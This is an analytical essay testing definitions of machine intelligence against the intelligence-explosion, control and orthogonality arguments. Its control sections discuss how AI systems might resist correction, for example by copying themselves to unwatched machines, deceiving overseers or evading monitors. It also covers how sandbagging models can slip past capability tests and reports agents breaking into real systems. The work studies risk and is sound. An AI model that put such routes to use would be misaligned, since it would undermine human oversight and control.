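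Chollet also complains that tests of skill ignore how a system acquired the skill. The anytime test partly addresses this, because the agent never meets the same environment twice and has to learn each one. But a program whose designers had foreseen the environments would still score well. The 2021 and 2025 studies measured only what their subjects could already do. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that their measures could also apply to learning, if testers graded tasks by how much training and help the learner receives and by what it must already know. They describe this as a research programme for years to come, and it would need something like Chollet's accounting of priors and experience.

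## The growth premise under each definition

The growth premise is that machine intelligence can go far past the human level, with each generation helping to build a more intelligent one. Its plausibility depends on what is supposed to increase between generations. A machine could improve in either learning efficiency or skill at AI research with little or no improvement in the other.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

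I. J. Good set out the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to control it. Müller and Cannon include this condition when they quote the sentence.

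Under Good's definition, a machine is ultraintelligent if it outperforms people at intellectual work, however it acquired the ability. This makes the first step of the argument true by definition, since a machine that was worse than people at designing machines would not qualify. But the definition doesn't determine how much better each successive machine would be.

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill this gap in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguishes AI, which is of at least human level, from AI+, which is more intelligent than any person, and AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will probably come within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades more. All three predictions are subject to what he calls defeaters, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines.

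The step from AI to AI+ requires a method of building AI that developers can easily improve. Machine learning probably qualifies, since developers can improve the algorithm or train the model for longer. Copying a human brain in software may not qualify, because a more accurate copy would be no more intelligent than the original.

The step from AI+ to AI++ repeats Good's argument and depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, the thesis that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one that built it, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level at the 49th step. Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10 per cent gain might lead to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. If the gains kept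 halving, the total increase would never exceed about 21 per cent.

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he still finds proportionality plausible. He argues that even among people, modest differences in design ability have large effects. His example is that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. This is thin support, because the example compares two people and does not show what happens beyond the human range. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 contributions about his article and was mildly disappointed that nobody had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

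The conclusion still has serious supporters. The philosopher Thorstad lists Bostrom and Russell among its defenders and says that a nontrivial minority of current AI researchers endorse it.

### Chollet's case against an explosion

Chollet argued against the argument's growth premise in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", two years before he published his definition of intelligence. He later repeated part of his case in an interview, AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, objecting that the idea of an explosion relies on an implicit definition of intelligence.

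In the essay, he argues that intelligence is tied to a situation. A human brain in the body of an octopus might never learn to use its eight limbs, because human brains come prepared for hands, a mouth and a pair of moving eyes. Children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence. He infers that improving the brain alone could not make a mind arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt could not increase a factory's output without limit. He adds that if the brain were the limiting factor, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have exceptional power over the world.

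Chollet also thinks the argument misidentifies who builds AI. In his view, civilization builds it over a very long time, with the help of books, computers and mathematics, and no single person could. A superhuman AI would be one more contributor, and could not build a greater AI by itself either. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) draws a related distinction between an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. In those terms, Chollet thinks human progress has mostly been growth in techne.

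Chollet's remaining argument is that science already improves its own tools, yet its progress has been roughly linear. Physics, for example, advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. As knowledge accumulates, researchers need more years of training, their fields become narrower, and they find it harder to coordinate. He expects similar bottlenecks to slow any system that improves itself.

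Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the risk argument, answers Chollet's essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He disputes Chollet's use of the "no free lunch" theorem, which concerns averages over all possible problems. He argues that some patterns are much more common than others in the real world, so one method can be more general than another in a useful sense.

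His illustration uses programs that predict coin tosses. One program always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent, which is ideal for a single kind of biased coin and bad for most others. Another uses a rule due to Laplace. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives heads a probability of

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, a program that predicts from past frequencies would estimate the chance of heads at about 67 per cent. Given enough tosses, it can learn the bias of any coin. A person can also notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable pattern and favours the simpler ones, could do still more. None of them would beat guessing if every sequence were equally likely, but in our world some sequences are more likely than others.

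Yudkowsky seems right about this, and Chollet's later definition is compatible with it, since that definition lets one system have a wider scope than another. The octopus example doesn't help Chollet much either. Yudkowsky asks why it would matter if an AI needed three days to learn to control an octopus's body.

He also denies that differences between people show where the limits are. All human brains have nearly the same design, and the fact that even the cleverest chimpanzee could not build a rocket did not show that people couldn't. His favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go in three days by playing against itself and far surpassed the best human players. No person could have reinvented Go strategy alone and then beaten the masters.

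AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a machine can overtake centuries of accumulated human skill in one domain, but poor evidence of intelligence in Chollet's later sense, because it played far more games in its three days of training than a person could play in a lifetime.

On the role of civilization, Yudkowsky cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who were coordinating their moves online, led by four chess masters. He takes this as evidence that human brains combine poorly because they can communicate only by speech and writing. A machine with fast internal communication might not have that problem. He asks what makes building AI different from chess, where a single machine did overtake everyone. One possible answer is that a chess program can practise entirely inside a computer, whereas AI research also needs chips, electricity and experiments that take time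 to run.

Yudkowsky disputes only part of Chollet's argument about linear progress. He points out that the world economy has grown exponentially, which Chollet had said no complex real-world system could do. But he broadly agrees that science has progressed linearly in recent history, and blames human bureaucracy. If it has, that is some evidence of diminishing returns, because many more people were doing physics in the second half of the century than in the first.

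Yudkowsky offers contrary evidence from evolution. The brains of human ancestors kept growing for millions of years, although large brains use a lot of energy, and he infers that the returns to brain size were increasing at the time. Even if they were, they could still diminish beyond the human level.

Chollet did not show that an intelligence explosion is impossible, nor did Yudkowsky show that one is likely. Yudkowsky says he was only judging whether Chollet's arguments were valid. Chollet's point about bottlenecks is still a reason to doubt the proportionality thesis.

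### Is there a ceiling on efficiency?

Under Chollet's definition, the growth premise is that machines can become far more efficient than people at acquiring skills. In 2019, he wrote that there was no prior reason to treat human efficiency as an upper bound, and that researchers might build systems that generalize better than people or over a wider range of tasks.

Chollet has since put more emphasis on a limit to intelligence. In a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he describes it as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He says increasing intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, because once the ball is nearly round, further improvement is marginal. Towell takes him to mean that people are already close to the bound.

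Chollet's formula supports part of this. The quick learner in the earlier example scored five times as high as the slow one because it absorbed its lesson the first time. No better way of learning could raise its score with the same priors and lessons, because the formula counts the lesson in full the first time it appears. A system that chose its own lessons might need less information, but it would still need enough to write a program that passes.

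For a given task, starting point and curriculum, efficiency has a maximum. The formula measures in bits the information a learner uses, so a learner with 80 per cent of the maximum efficiency uses only a quarter more information than a perfect one. If people were that close to the maximum, machines could not become much more intelligent than people at those tasks, however many generations of them were built.

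The formula doesn't show how close people are to the bound, though. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently arrived near an upper limit on intelligence. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra used about half as many moves as the median human player, but its priors were probably far greater, so the result doesn't show that it learns more efficiently or that ordinary people are at least a factor of two from the bound.

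Towell objects that people are close to the limit only on the kinds of problem they evolved to solve. He thinks people can relate only about seven things to each other at once. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to think about them a few at a time. His main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which depend on interactions among thousands of components.

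AlphaFold may owe its success to data and built-in knowledge, so it doesn't prove that machines are more efficient learners. But Towell's objection still reveals a gap in the argument from the ceiling, because Chollet's formula averages over tasks, and a task that a system can't learn adds nothing to its total. Suppose that a scope contains 100 tasks of equal value with the same maximum score. If people learn five of them with 90 per cent of the greatest possible efficiency and can't learn the rest, they average 4.5 per cent of the maximum. A machine that learned all 100 with the same efficiency would average 90 per cent, 20 times as much, even though it would be no more efficient than people on the five tasks that both can learn.

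The ceiling also doesn't apply to speed. Chollet treats speed, memory and recall as separate from intelligence, and thinks people can get most of these advantages from external tools. His formula leaves out computing power, so a learner at the ceiling gets the same score no matter how fast it runs or how many copies of it are running.

Chalmers also separates speed from intelligence, but he discusses a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky that relies on speed alone. Suppose that computing speed doubles for every two years of work by the designers, and that human-level machines take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process before then, and making chips may take time that faster thinking cannot shorten.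 But the example shows that a machine's capacity to do intellectual work could grow enormously while its score on Chollet's measure stayed the same.

### Efficient learning or skill at research?

The growth premise depends on machines that can build better machines. Good defined his machine by what it could do, and Chalmers suggested programming ability as one capacity that might amplify itself. Neither account requires the machine to have learned its skills efficiently.

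The near-complete expert from the earlier example, which starts with nine tenths of the solution and can score at most about 0.11, could still be better at AI research than anyone alive. If developers, human or machine, gave each successor still more knowledge and practice, skill could rise a long way while intelligence in Chollet's sense stayed low. A skilled but inefficient system might also design an efficient one. Chalmers notes that a self-amplifying ability does not have to bring other abilities with it directly, as long as it improves the capacity to build systems that have them.

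Someone who shares Chollet's outlook could reply that research differs from chess or an examination because nobody knows the answer to an open problem, so nobody can write it into a machine in advance. Each generation would also face problems that the last one had not met, so a system that relied on prepared answers would soon run out of them.

This reply is partly right. A machine doesn't need to know the answer if it has the time and computing power to try many candidates and check them, and how much it needs depends on the research. Suppose an efficient learner needs 10 trials to find an improvement and an inefficient one needs 1,000. If a trial takes a minute, as a small change to a piece of code might, the difference is between 10 minutes and about 17 hours, which hardly matters. If a trial means training a large model for a month, the difference is between 10 months and 83 years. Running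 trials in parallel would save time but require far more computing power.

Skill is therefore probably enough to make improvements that machines can easily test. Efficient learning matters more where evidence is slow or expensive to collect, and nobody knows how much of the research needed to build more capable AI is like that. A low score on Chollet's measure is a reason to expect slower growth, but it does not rule out growth.

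### The shape of growth on a psychometric scale

In item response theory, the same series of machines can fit both Good's intelligence explosion and Chollet's linear progress. The table shows six generations, each two units higher in ability than the last, tested on a task of difficulty 5 under the one-parameter model.

| Generation | Ability | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
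| 1 | 0 | 0.007 to 1 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.05 to 1 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.37 to 1 | 27% |
| 4 | 6 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 8 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 10 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

Across these six generations, ability rises in a straight line. The odds of success grow exponentially, because each step multiplies them by about 7.4, while the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve that levels off near 100 per cent. Chollet writes that self-improving systems show "linear or sigmoidal improvement" in practice, and Yudkowsky answers that the record shows exponential growth. Chollet could support his claim with the column for ability or for chance of success, and Yudkowsky could support his with the column for odds.

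Measuring economic output would not settle their actual dispute. Output has a unit, so it makes sense to ask whether it is growing exponentially. But exponential growth in output doesn't imply exponential growth in intelligence, and ability has no natural unit for measuring its growth.

Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. Repeated gains of 10 per cent become equal steps of about 0.095 on a natural logarithmic scale, which is steady growth with no explosion. He proposes using only measures that fit our intuitive sense of how intelligent a system is. That may work for comparing a mouse with a person, but people have little intuition for comparing two machines that are both far more intelligent than they are.

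### Restating the premise without a scale

Chalmers also offers a version that does not mention intelligence. It requires a capacity $G$ that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a capacity $H$ that we care about, such as the ability to do science. Unless a defeater intervenes, both will grow far beyond the human level if three conditions hold: people can build a system with more $G$ than they have, more $G$ always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with $G$, and enough $G$ brings as much $H$ as we like.

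This avoids the argument over the word "intelligence", but "proportionate" still requires ratios. In Chalmers's formal version, if one system has twice as much $G$ as another, it must be able to build systems with at least twice as much $G$, but item response theory cannot define "twice as much".

Universal psychometrics allows a weaker version of the growth premise, because it places a system's abilities and a task's demands on the same scales. The premise is then that machines' abilities at AI research will come to exceed the demands of building a more able successor, and that this will remain true for many generations. This version requires only that we can tell whether the abilities or the demands are higher.

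Here is an invented series with a single research ability. The last two columns show the same numbers squared, as an example of a different scale.

| Generation | Ability | Demand of building the next | Ability, squared | Demand, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.4 | 25 | 19.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.8 | 36 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 7 | 7.2 | 49 | 51.8 |

Ability grows steadily on the first scale and accelerates on the second, but on both the process stops at the fourth generation, whose ability is too low to build a fifth. It would stop at the same generation on any other scale that kept the levels in the same order. In this version, Chollet's bottlenecks are reasons to expect the demands to rise faster than the abilities.

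Research draws on several abilities, and a weakness in one can stop it. A machine might write excellent code but choose poor experiments. Much also depends on whether the machine can recognise its own failures. By the usual definition, a system whose ability equals a task's demand succeeds half the time. If it can check its work, ten independent attempts give it a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one success. If a project consists of ten such steps and nobody can detect a mistake until the end, the system's chance of getting them all right is about 0.1 per cent.

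Nobody has yet measured the demands of building a successor in this way. The closest evidence comes from AI companies, on how much of their own research AI can already do. According to an index Anthropic published in September 2026, its Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for caution.

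This finding is relevant to the psychometric version of the premise because it concerns which research tasks a system can handle. It is not evidence that Claude has become more intelligent in Chollet's sense, since the index does not measure how much knowledge and practice the models needed.

Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of progress, but at this stage that is only weak evidence about the proportionality thesis. Suppose that the work Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of the total time, that Claude now does it instantly, and that everything else takes as long as before. Research would then take 74 per cent of the original time, so it would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, machines would have to eliminate half of the original time. At this level of automation, we should therefore expect no doubling, whether or not the growth premise is true.

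By the same arithmetic, an explosion would require faster thinking to shorten nearly all research work. Yudkowsky guessed that making AI researchers think 1,000 times as fast might make progress only 50 times as fast. Even a 50-fold speedup would be possible only if no more than about 2 per cent of research time now went on things that faster thinking cannot shorten, such as waiting for a large model to train. He expects that researchers thinking that fast would switch to smaller experiments that finish sooner. They would then have to learn as much from less evidence, so efficiency in Chollet's sense would start to matter.

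## The control premise under each definition

Müller and Cannon summarise the usual case for the control premise as the claim that anything more intelligent than people is hard to control. A definition of intelligence supports this reasoning only if systems that score high on it are hard to control. Drawing reassurance from a low score requires a different claim, that low-scoring systems are safe. Neither total reward nor learning efficiency supports either claim. Ability profiles do better, but only because they don't reduce intelligence to a single score.

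Control here means that people can stop a system, change it or switch it off. A system *resists correction* if it carries on despite their efforts. The premise is about whether a system could resist, not whether it would try, which depends on its goals.

### Four imagined systems

- The *hacker* is a program that breaks into computers better than any human expert. Its developers built in everything it knows, and it never learns.
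- The *quick learner* picks up new skills from a handful of examples but never gets beyond the level of a competent amateur.
- The *slow learner* needs thousands of times as much practice as a person. Its developers have given it vast amounts of data and computing power, and it now performs at expert level in most fields.
- The *mind-blind system* is excellent at everything, including learning, except working out what people and other agents believe, want or intend.

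Nobody can calculate either formal score for systems like these, so the ranks below (1 is highest) are estimates based on how the formulas work. Learning efficiency appears twice because the order depends on the skill threshold.

| System | Reward earned | Learning efficiency, amateur threshold | Learning efficiency, expert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | 4 | 4 | 3= |
| Quick learner | 3 | 1 | 3= |
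| Slow learner | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Mind-blind system | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Like Deep Blue, the hacker earns little reward because it is good at only one thing. The mind-blind system ranks first even though it can't deal with people, because environments with short programs account for most of the score, and a short program is unlikely to contain anything like a human mind. Universal intelligence therefore gives almost no weight to an ability that matters a good deal for escaping human control.

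The quick learner's low ceiling reduces its reward less than one might expect, because the simplest environments require little skill. The quick learner ranks below the slow learner only because the slow learner has practiced in advance. If both had to learn each environment from scratch, the slow learner would miss the early rewards and might fall behind.

The hacker scores about zero on learning efficiency at either threshold, because its built-in solutions leave almost no generalization difficulty in computer security and it fails everywhere else. The quick learner drops from first place to joint last when the threshold rises from amateur to expert, because it never reaches expert level.

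These rankings would mislead anyone responsible for security. The hacker ranks last or joint last in every column, yet it may be the most dangerous of the four to a hospital's computers today. The quick learner ranks first in one column, but a competent expert could stop it.

We can't rank the systems by their ability profiles until we specify a task. The next table gives invented ability levels for the systems, on scales like those of Zhou and colleagues but extended above level 5, and the levels that two invented tasks require. "Learning during the task" means the difficulty of what a system can learn while it acts, regardless of how quickly it learns.

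| | Computer security | Planning | Modelling other minds | Learning during the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Quick learner | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Slow learner | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Mind-blind system | 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| *Demands of breaking into an unattended network* | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| *Demands of holding out for a month against people trying to stop it* | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

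Every system except the quick learner can break into the unattended network, but none of the four can hold out for a month. The slow learner falls short only in learning, and the mind-blind system only in modelling other minds.

The profile ranks the hacker above the quick learner for the break-in, which no column of the earlier table does. The three approaches disagree because the profile counts only the abilities the task requires, the reward measure averages those abilities with thousands of irrelevant ones, and Chollet's formula subtracts credit for whatever the developers built in.

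### Does it matter how a system got its skill?

One could argue that efficiency is irrelevant because harm comes from skill. A system that shuts down a power grid does the same damage whether it learned how from ten examples or ten billion. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when the only aim is to handle a task as originally specified. He objects to measuring skill alone when a system has to handle situations its creator did not plan for. An attack on a familiar kind of target may not involve any such situations.

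There is evidence of such skill. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real organizations during security tests, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged. Nobody had designed those systems to be solvable, so the agents' skill was not confined to artificial exercises. But the break-ins don't show that the agents learn efficiently, because their models had trained on enormous amounts of text and code, and nobody has separated what the agents worked out on the spot from what they already knew.

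The reply is that a struggle for control keeps producing situations that nobody trained for. People who discover an attack change passwords, disconnect machines, set traps and call in help. A system that can't adapt will repeat methods that no longer work, so people can outmanoeuvre it, as ordinary players did with OpenAI Five.

Müller and Cannon use a foot soldier and a general to illustrate the difference between instrumental and general intelligence, but the illustration also fits this reply. The foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, and the problem stays much the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may give up one battle to win the war. According to the reply, a system would need to be more like the general to stay out of human control for long.

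The ability to adapt makes little difference to an attack that is over in a day but a very large difference to one that lasts a month. Suppose that people try one new countermeasure a day against a system that can't learn, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of stopping it for good. The system has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the first day but only a 4 per cent chance of surviving 30 days. If a second system can learn its way around nine in ten of the countermeasures that would have stopped the first, its chances are 99 per cent for one day and 74 per cent for 30.

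In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI agent could attack simulated networks with and without a defender. The defender was a second AI agent that secured the machines and reacted to intrusions. In one exercise, the attacker took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. In another, the defender only slowed the attacker by a factor of three and reduced the number of machines it took over by 45 per cent. Across all the scenarios, the attacker's success rate against a defender ranged from 0 to 55 per cent.

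This supports the reply, since the attacker's skill against a passive target clearly overstated what it could do against an active one. It is weaker evidence that the attacker failed to adapt, because the defenders also closed security gaps, which stops even an attacker that learns quickly. Most of the researchers work for security companies, which have an interest in showing that automated defence works.

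The reply is also limited because a system that no longer learns can still handle many new situations. Chollet describes a skill program as frozen but still able to adapt to new situations within its task. AlphaGo beat people from board positions that had never occurred before because the rules of Go stayed the same. A frozen system becomes obsolete sooner if people can change the rules than if they can change only the position.

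The hacker's developers, or anyone who stole it, could also do the learning for it by updating it between attacks. The slow learner could retrain itself if it kept its computing power, but computing power would not give it more evidence. If people have changed their defences once, it has only one example to learn from. It could simulate millions of guesses about what they will do next, but it can't check the guesses without acting.

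The argument from skill therefore shows that a low score on Chollet's measure doesn't make a system safe. But it doesn't establish the control premise, which concerns a lasting loss of control and not just serious damage. Skill alone would be enough for a lasting loss only if the attack left nobody able to respond, or if people never found out about it. In a longer struggle, the system would need to learn difficult enough things in time. It could do that while using far more information than a person would, so efficiency is only a rough guide to whether it would succeed in learning them.

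### Abilities that exceed the demands of resisting correction

Universal psychometrics offers a way to restate the control premise without the word "intelligence". Let $a_i$ be a system's level on ability $i$, and let $d_i(r)$ be the level of that ability required to resist correction by a particular route $r$. The premise becomes the claim that, for some future system and for at least one route,

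$$a_i > d_i(r) \quad \text{for every ability } i \text{ that the route requires}$$

A system needs only one working route out of human control, so a weakness in one ability makes it safe on its own only if every available route requires more of that ability than the system has. The mind-blind system's weakness therefore offers less protection than the table suggests. The system would fail at deceiving its overseers for a month, but it might copy itself to machines that nobody watches, which requires almost no understanding of people.

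The restated premise names abilities that researchers can look for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several that a system would need, including the ability to conceal its behaviour from overseers, plan and act autonomously in complex environments, evade attempts to regain control, and persuade people. Anyone who doubts the control premise can say which of these abilities machines will lack, and for how long.

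The restatement also makes the premise depend on what people do, because better safeguards raise the demands of escaping control. A system less intelligent than its overseers could escape if they were careless, while a very capable system might stay under control if the demands rose as fast as its abilities.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think this could happen in computer security, because attackers and defenders can use the same models and so improve together. In their tests, a small model achieved almost nothing as an attacker, but as a defender it did as well as a leading model in several scenarios, which suggests that defending can demand less than attacking. In the hardest scenario, however, the small model noticed the intruder ten times sooner than the leading model did and still lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as fell with no defence. It had failed to change the passwords and had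 locked itself out. Relying on AI defenders is also circular, because somebody has to keep the defenders under control.

An ability below a task's demand doesn't rule out success either. In IRT's one-parameter model, a system whose ability is five units below a task's difficulty has a 0.7 per cent chance of success. With 500 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 97 per cent. But people would respond to any failed attempt they noticed, so the attempts would be independent only if the failures went undetected.

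### Predicting dangerous abilities

Researchers have begun to measure some of these abilities with IRT and demand levels, mostly in computer security. The most common method uses *time horizons*. Testers record or estimate how long each task takes a human expert, treat that time as the task's difficulty, and find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as an application of IRT that links an otherwise unitless ability to a quantity people can interpret.

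*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025) applied the method to attacks on computer systems, using estimates of how long the tasks would take people. The best models of July 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks that would take an expert six minutes. By 2026 the figure was about three hours, according to a study with ten security professionals described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The two studies are not directly comparable, but each found a doubling time of five or six months for recent models.

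The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, and two models released soon afterwards considerably outperformed that trend, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Other work connects difficulty levels to risk more directly. AISI also grades security tasks by the expertise they require, from a non-expert's to that of a government's attackers. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends using these grades as a convenient proxy for real-world risk, but acknowledges that the risk also depends on how attackers' resources compare with defenders'. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) orders security tasks by how long people took to solve them and uses ten of them as risk indicators. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about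 99 per cent of the easy tasks, 50 per cent of the medium ones and 14 per cent of the hard ones. The choice of indicator therefore depends on whether a risk analyst cares about what a model can do reliably or occasionally.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using a new model's benchmark scores to forecast how much it would help people cause harm, with separate predictors for biology and computer security. This resembles the use of ability profiles, though so far it is only a proposal.

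The study closest to the restated premise is *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It scored 13 language models on misaligned motives, capability to cause harm and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. It also ran 400 simulated cases in which a model could pursue a harmful aim while another model looked for misbehaviour. A case counted as a failure of control if the model achieved the aim undetected. Across the 13 models, the combined score correlated at 0.84 with the failure rate.

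GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but in the simulations, loss of control occurred far more readily with Gemini. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to Gemini's ability to evade monitoring. Capability scores alone would not have predicted this, which is a good reason to prefer a profile to a single score.

However, the correlation of 0.84 falls to 0.57 for individual scenarios, which corresponds to about a third of the variation in failure rates. Each scenario also combined one motive, one capability and one means of evasion from the list that the component tests covered, so the study mainly shows that tests of the parts predict the results of a simulation built from those parts. The monitor also read the record of each run only after the run had finished, so it never intervened.

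Some uses of IRT in AI safety measure what a model tends to do rather than its dangerous abilities. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted IRT models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. The "abilities" they found were strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. A model could score well on all three and still be able to resist correction very effectively. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) also measures propensities alongside capabilities, on the grounds that both are needed to predict behaviour.

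Fonseca Rivera and colleagues offer a check that is useful for measuring dangerous abilities because it can detect test-takers that hide what they can do. It looks for improbable patterns of answers, such as getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. When they instructed models to change their behaviour on only some of the questions, the check caught at least 80 per cent of these cases but also flagged 10 per cent of ordinary models. A system that answered exactly as a weaker one would, passing the easy questions and failing all the hard ones, would not produce an improbable pattern, so testers could catch it only if they had a record of its earlier ability. Low scores are therefore least trustworthy for the systems that the control premise is about.

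### Beyond human testers

The control premise concerns systems far beyond the human level, and almost no tests exist for systems at that level. Only six tasks in AISI's set would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task, partly because success rates without the limit are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

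Longer tasks would help for a while, but a scale based on human working time cannot assign a value to a task that no human can complete. *BRIDGE* (2026) offers a partial solution. It estimates each task's difficulty from machines' results and finds that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Researchers can then estimate human times for tasks that nobody has timed. If the line continued far enough, it would assign some task 500 years of human work, but no observation could confirm that figure.

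Checking the answers is a separate problem, and it is harder for some tasks than for others. A tester who hides a file on a locked computer can tell at once whether a system has retrieved it, even if no person could have done so. But if the task is to plan how to deceive a government for a year, experts might not recognise a superhuman plan as good, and the only conclusive test would be to carry it out.

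Ratings of test questions may not extend to open conflict, even for abilities at or below the human level. The demands of resisting correction change as people respond, unlike those of a written question. Zhou and colleagues' predictions lost accuracy even on new benchmarks, and real conflict differs from a test much more than one benchmark differs from another. AISI cautions that its simulated networks have no active defenders and that models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so its results can't show whether a model could attack a well-defended system.

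Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. None of the studies gave strong grounds to expect its findings to hold outside the laboratory. The two studies of whether systems can copy themselves without help had conflicting results.

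The review covers only models available up to mid-2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable. But Uuk and colleagues also identify a limit that better models and tests may not remove. To test whether a system could defeat people who were really trying to stop it, researchers would have to let it try under realistic conditions, which no responsible researcher would do for the most dangerous abilities.

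## The orthogonality thesis under each definition

People use the term "orthogonality thesis" for two claims. The *possibility claim* is that a mind could have more or less any combination of intelligence and final goal. The *independence claim* is that intelligence and goals are unrelated in the systems people build, so we could not use a system's intelligence to predict anything about what it will try to do.

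The possibility claim can be true even if the independence claim is false. Someone could build a car without brakes, but nearly every car has them because buyers want them and the law requires them. Similarly, a highly intelligent machine devoted to making paperclips might be possible even if no developer ever built one.

Bostrom writes that intelligence and goals "could in principle" go together, which supports only the possibility claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also treats the thesis only as the lack of a guarantee. Making a system very good at choosing means to its goals does not ensure that it will care about human welfare or dislike power. But statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which suggests the independence claim. Müller and Cannon explain the term with a graph that has intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, but add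 that probably neither fits on a single axis. To look for a correlation, a researcher has to pick one feature of goals or behaviour that comes in degrees, such as honesty.

Confusing the two claims leads to bad arguments on both sides. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a test of machine ethics based on science fiction, reports that its data seem to challenge the orthogonality thesis. It argues that systems approaching general intelligence naturally acquire common sense, which makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. Such data can count against the independence claim, but no number of well-behaved models could show that a badly behaved one is impossible. It is also a mistake to conclude that a hostile superintelligence is likely just because it is possible.

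*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic" because evolved intelligence always comes with values. This objection also applies mainly to the independence claim. But all the evolved minds we know share one origin, and a machine with a different origin might not follow the pattern.

### Reward supplied from outside

Suppose an agent scores close to the maximum on Legg and Hutter's measure. We connect it to a camera and a program that counts the paperclips in view, and use the count as its reward. If we then swap in a program that counts trees, the same agent, with the same score, will try to get more trees in view instead. The possibility claim is nearly true by construction on this measure, because the environment supplies the reward.

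Under universal psychometrics, the orthogonality thesis is only nearly true, because a developer can reward only what a program can measure, and nobody knows how to write a program that measures human flourishing. The universal psychometrics measure also gives very little weight to environments as complex as a real factory, so a high-scoring agent could still be bad at making paperclips.

Bostrom's paperclip agent could be a superb planner and still score low on this measure. If it cared only about paperclips, it would do badly at chess, the coin game and almost everything else in the sum. To score well, it would have to work for whatever each environment rewards, at least for as long as the test lasts. The measure therefore suits a system whose users set its goals better than it suits a system with a fixed goal of its own.

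Müller and Cannon point out that AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest score, cannot revise its reward function. Hutter defined AIXI that way, so this is not a discovery about intelligence. They cite the philosopher Vassend, who finds nothing in formal decision theory that prevents an agent from updating its utility function (the values it assigns to outcomes) while keeping its probabilities fixed. One could define such an agent, but it would score lower on Legg and Hutter's measure whenever a revision led it away from the reward.

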